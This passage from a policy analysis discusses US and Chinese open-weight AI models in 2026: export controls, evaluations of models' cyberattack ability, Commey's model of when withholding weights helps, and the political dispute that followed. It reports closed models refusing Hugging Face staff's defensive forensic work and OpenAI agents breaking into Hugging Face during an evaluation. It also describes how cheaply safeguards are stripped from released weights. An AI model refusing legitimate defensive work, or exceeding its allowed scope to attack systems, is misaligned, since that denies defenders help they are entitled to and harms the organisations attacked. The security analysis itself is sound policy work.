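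Open models appeal to other countries partly because they offer independence, but the more independence they offer, the less influence their supplier gets. This is a problem for the geostrategic argument. The United States would still benefit if its models kept other countries from relying on China's, but those countries would not become dependent on the United States.

China has addressed the wish for independence more directly. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American Plan in July 2025, called for cross-border work on open-source AI, shared resources and lower barriers to using the technology. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for openness and sharing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. China's motives are also strategic, and Daniels and Dohmen see open models as part of both countries' efforts to gain soft power.

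### What if Beijing limits access?

China may not keep sharing its best models. In July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced closed and open models, including some not yet released at the time.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, and companies could still offer foreigners access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry promised near-automatic licences for open-source releases, Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*.

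The proposed list covers large models that meet criteria such as having more than 2 trillion weights, taking over 10^26 computing operations to train, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Stan (2026) reported these criteria in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster. China would ban the export of large models trained on what it classes as "core data".

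So far, the rules have not stopped major releases. The same account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and received permission for open-source release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Moonshot launched the model as a paid service a week after the proposal and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them on that date. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing does not appear to have published final rules by early December.

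Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply of Chinese open models, though it isn't doing so now. She expects that a cut-off would hurt foreign startups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

Because these users rely on new releases, the supplier of an open model has some power over them. This partly answers the objection that publishing weights gives up all control. The supplier's power depends on the alternatives. By Raschka's measure, a user who switched from the best Chinese open model to the best American one in December 2026 would lose about three months of progress, in addition to the work of switching.

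If China cut off access to its open models, foreign users would need a new source, and American developers could supply them. But Washington had also shown in June that it would restrict foreign access to American AI. Governments that had just lost one supplier would have good reason to ask whether American developers would remain free to publish their best models.

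## Can the government promote open models and still manage the security risks?

The government can manage some of the security risks, but mostly before a developer releases the weights. It can test models, help defenders prepare, and choose what its own agencies and contractors use. It cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and it has little control over what Chinese companies publish.

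The Plan's section on open models does not discuss how to manage their security risks. Those risks grew harder to ignore in 2026, when open models became able to carry out long stretches of a simulated cyberattack on their own.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to block harmful requests or ban people who misuse the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still do so, but people with the weights can often undo that training. This costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026).

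Removing the safeguards does not make a model more capable, so the danger depends on what the best open models can do. Elsewhere in the Plan, the White House asks CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, in addition to checking Chinese models for censorship.

CAISI has since evaluated several Chinese open models. In 2025, it found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones. By July 2026 the performance gap was smaller. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models and helped develop cyberattacks when asked.

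### How soon do open models reach dangerous abilities?

The best evidence is on cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and then had them attack simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched those released just under seven months earlier. In 2025, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones.

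AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated company had no one defending it, so a real company should be harder to break into.

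In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a slightly longer estimate, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The difference does not necessarily mean the gap has grown, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models.

The House committees argue that nobody should count on a six-month gap any more. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier. Five months is within AISI's range, so this finding does little to challenge the estimates. But Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and five months later anyone could download a model about as good at building such tools.

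Defenders may also have less time than a gap of several months suggests. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

There are also signs of real harm. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI seemed to begin materialising in October. Neither account shows how much more the attacker could do with the open model than with other tools.

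### When does withholding a model help?

Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this, with three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, who can steal a model, distil it or find a foreign substitute.
- Opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get.
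- Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

If a model is withheld, adversaries and defenders each have a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of finding a substitute within t years, where λ is the group's rate of acquisition. If adversaries have the higher rate, withholding the model gives them a head start.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. Without a release, adversaries therefore have a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year, and defenders 50%. A public release raises both chances to 100%, so defenders gain more (50 percentage points) than adversaries (39).

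Commey also gives a case in which a release helps adversaries more than defenders. If the adversaries' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, the release adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway.

These gains do not settle whether to release a model, because release also helps opportunistic attackers. Few of them would have found a substitute, so they gain nearly the model's full benefit. Commey therefore also weighs the everyday benefits of access, the harm from casual misuse, how many defenders the model reaches, how far safeguards deter attackers and hinder defenders, and the lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights. In a simplified version of this analysis, release is better only if adversaries find substitutes faster than some threshold rate. If casual misuse is severe enough, no such threshold exists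 and controlled access is always better.

With all the baseline numbers, the four policies score as follows. Higher is better, and all the scores are negative because harms outweigh benefits.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release after 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

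Safeguards make a large difference here even though experts can remove them, because they still put off casual attackers.

The numbers are illustrative. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them and controlled access in 18%. With wider ranges for the inputs, the two were almost tied, at 33% and 32%. The model is more useful for showing what a government would need to measure. Nobody has yet measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes.

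Z.ai has tried a short version of the top-scoring policy. In August 2026 it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Commey's baseline, defenders take almost five months on average to turn access into working protection. By his formula, a typical defender has about a 9% chance of being protected before either the public release or an adversary's substitute arrives if the window is two weeks, and a 72% chance if it is 1.72 years.

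### Do defenders need open models?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions with the closed models Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that these models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The staff finished the job with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

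The case shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that will not refuse them, but not that everyone else needs the same model. Commey suggests that closed providers could offer identified emergency responders a less restricted mode, or that organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without publishing it. But such arrangements have to exist before an attack, and a small charity or a volunteer programmer may not qualify. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and a self-hosted model as a backup.

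Brookings also argues that open models can be more secure because anyone can examine them. Outside researchers do find weaknesses this way, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. But models are harder to inspect and correct than open-source software, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code to find and fix a faulty line. And when a developer fixes a model, people who prefer the old version can keep using it.

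### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes several proposals from that year. One would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Another would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all the proposals.

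Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the argument. The model scored close to the best American models at a much lower price. David Sacks, who had signed the Plan and was by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

The administration then tried to distinguish open innovation from theft. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he defended "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation but called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

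The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a particular model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that Moonshot denied the accusation and that Lambert thought Fable came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. The House committees later cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Those findings are stronger evidence that the practice exists than that it explains Kimi K3's abilities.

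On 24 July, companies published their letter in defence of open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, who conceded that developers lose control of weights after release but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that the government should deal with unlawful distillation separately. A later version on Microsoft's website has about 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. According to Just Security, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and measures against distillation by Chinese companies.

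Many signatories had money at stake, as did the closed laboratories on the other side. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers. After the industry protested, they decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

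On 4 August, the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. The framework covers only closed models, as Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* reported. A day later, *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials might include open models in future.

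The exemption is odd from a security point of view, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release or withdraw it, whereas an open model has to be safe enough on the day it comes out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exemption also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese companies might not have volunteered their models anyway. Some developers of open models feared that the exemption would lead customers to prefer closed models, which would appear to have the government's approval.

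In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). At the same time, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees were investigating companies that used Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that such models could be capable, cheap and easy to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash's name is on the later version of the industry letter.

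The chairmen published their joint report on 20 November. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress created a $5 billion programme to remove. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

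They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Officials had already suggested disclosure requirements in the summer. The list is one of the more practical ideas because a company may not know that a supplier's product contains a renamed Chinese model, though it would not stop an attacker from using such a model.

Also in November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The administration does not appear to have imposed general restrictions on Chinese open models by early December.

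### What could the government do?

One option is to leave open models alone. Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers took over markets abroad. This is a good argument about competition, but it does not address the risk of a model that makes serious attacks easy.

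Just Security proposes requiring all capable models, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can offer them in the United States. This would treat countries equally and give developers a reason to take care, but criminals could still download a model that had failed. The tests would also have to measure what an open model can do after someone removes its safeguards, because its refusals during testing reveal little about that.

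**Banning Chinese models** from federal work or power stations would reduce the risk of hidden flaws in important systems, but not the risk of misuse by attackers. Adding companies to the Entity List may not stop even ordinary use of their models. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used a compressed version of its model that Nvidia had published.

The government could also take milder measures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish risk assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of their release. An article in War on the Rocks suggests requiring platforms like Hugging Face to scan the models they host and document each model's origin.

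The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, favours protecting American developers from legal claims over the open models they release. A startup that fears being sued for what other people do with its model may never publish it. But complete immunity would remove a reason to test the model first, so protection would make more sense for developers who meet a testing standard.

**The government could fund work on safer open models** through programmes like the Genesis Open Models Initiative. AISI has described possible methods in training, safeguarding, auditing and access. It says that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk, but acknowledges that none yet guarantees safety. Better methods would help every developer who adopted them.

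These options can be combined. Testing and safety research deal with misuse, while restrictions on Chinese models mostly deal with dependence and hidden flaws. Participants in the July dispute often treated the two problems as one.

### Does open release undermine export controls?

The White House wants American "dominance" in AI, and the Plan also calls for tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. These aims conflict with open release. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model could download one that an American company has already trained. It could also train its own model on the downloaded model's outputs, a method called distillation, without needing fake accounts. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China that distillation helps Chinese laboratories make up for their shortage of computing power.

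Supporters can answer that American open models give China little it lacks, since China's own open models are ahead by Raschka's measure. Chip controls still have an effect when weights are public, because a company needs chips to run a model for millions of customers and to train the next one. And "dominance" can mean that most of the world uses American technology, which requires giving others access to it.

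This answer works well while American open models are behind, but it becomes weaker if the Plan succeeds. An American open model that was clearly better than any Chinese model would attract users around the world, and it would also give Chinese developers and armed forces a capability they did not have.

The government could reduce the conflict by judging each release against what rivals can already get. An American model no more dangerous than Kimi or GLM would need little scrutiny, while one with new abilities in cyberattacks or biology would need a review before its weights were released. The thresholds NTIA proposed in 2024 would have allowed for this approach, but the August framework does not, because its reviews cover closed models and exempt open ones.
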